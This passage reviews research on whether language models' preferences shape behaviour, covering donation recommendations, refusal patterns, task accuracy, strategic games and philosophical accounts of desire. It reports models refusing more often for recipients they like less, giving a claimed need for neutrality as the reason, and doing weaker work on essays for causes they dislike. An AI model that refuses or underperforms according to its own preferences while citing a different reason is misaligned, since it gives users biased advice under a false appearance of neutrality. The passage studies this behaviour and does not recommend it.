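Preferences predict what models recommend. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 potential donation recipients. They ranked the recipients by each model's pairwise choices, then asked the model in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the model's choices and its recommendations had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. When a user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

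This is less surprising than it looks, since "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are similar questions. The prompt for pairs also said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged models to answer according to their own preferences. The result still matters to a user who expects neutral advice.

Refusals are more revealing, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues repeated each request until the model gave a recommendation, up to 100 times. All five models took more attempts when they liked the recipients less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing. With their favourite recipients, they nearly always said the decision was personal. With their least favourite, they gave that reason only 51 to 61 per cent of the time and often said they had to stay neutral.

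The effect mostly disappeared when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipient to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. No model showed a significant effect on longer tasks that involved using tools, but with only ten recipients per model, the test could have missed a small one.

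Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done. If so, the preferences could have more influence where instructions are vague. They also raise the possibility that the preferences are shallow associations from the training text, which are enough to rank charities but not to drive sustained effort.

Games are a further test, because the model's own moves help determine who gets what. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares utilities fitted to models' answers to one-off questions with those fitted to their moves in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered questions than when they played. The weight on inequality, which is central to Fehr and Schmidt's account of people's choices,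 was close to zero in both settings.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for the quality of a model's essays, but it is too reassuring for a model that advises people where to send their money or has to decide whom to help first.

### Are these dispositions desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply two philosophical tests for desire, neither of which requires feeling, to language agents. These are language models that a programmer has given a memory and the ability to make and revise plans. On the dispositional view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On the interpretationist view, an agent has a desire if attributing it, along with suitable beliefs, makes sense of the agent's behaviour.

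Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town of language agents. One agent's starting description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans. It was disposed to bring the party about, so it passes the dispositional test for having that goal. It also passes the interpretationist test, because its conversations that day would have little to connect them without the goal. On both views, the agent can have this goal even though a programmer supplied it.

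According to another account, the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If so, a system without conscious experience would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine an agent who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. Harsanyi's example of eating from hunger, with hardly a thought of enjoyment, supports their reply.

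Their argument is about agents with stored goals. It is harder to make the same case for a preference that researchers have fitted to a bare model's answers. If a model wanted to save 60 pandas and believed the prompt, it should have tended to write an essay more likely to win. None of the seven models reliably did. Crediting them with a desire to save pandas helps predict which of two options they will pick, but not how they will write.

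Preferences between charities come closer to being desires, because recommending a charity can get money to it. But a user has to ask for the recommendation first, so the disposition is narrow. The aversion to harmful causes is a better candidate for a desire, because nobody asked the models to do worse work, and a weaker entry makes it less likely that the sponsor will pay for the weapons. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the weaker work may just be a habit of refusal carried over into the writing. On the dispositional view, though, a desire that comes from training still counts as a desire, just as an animal's hunger does even though it comes from evolution.
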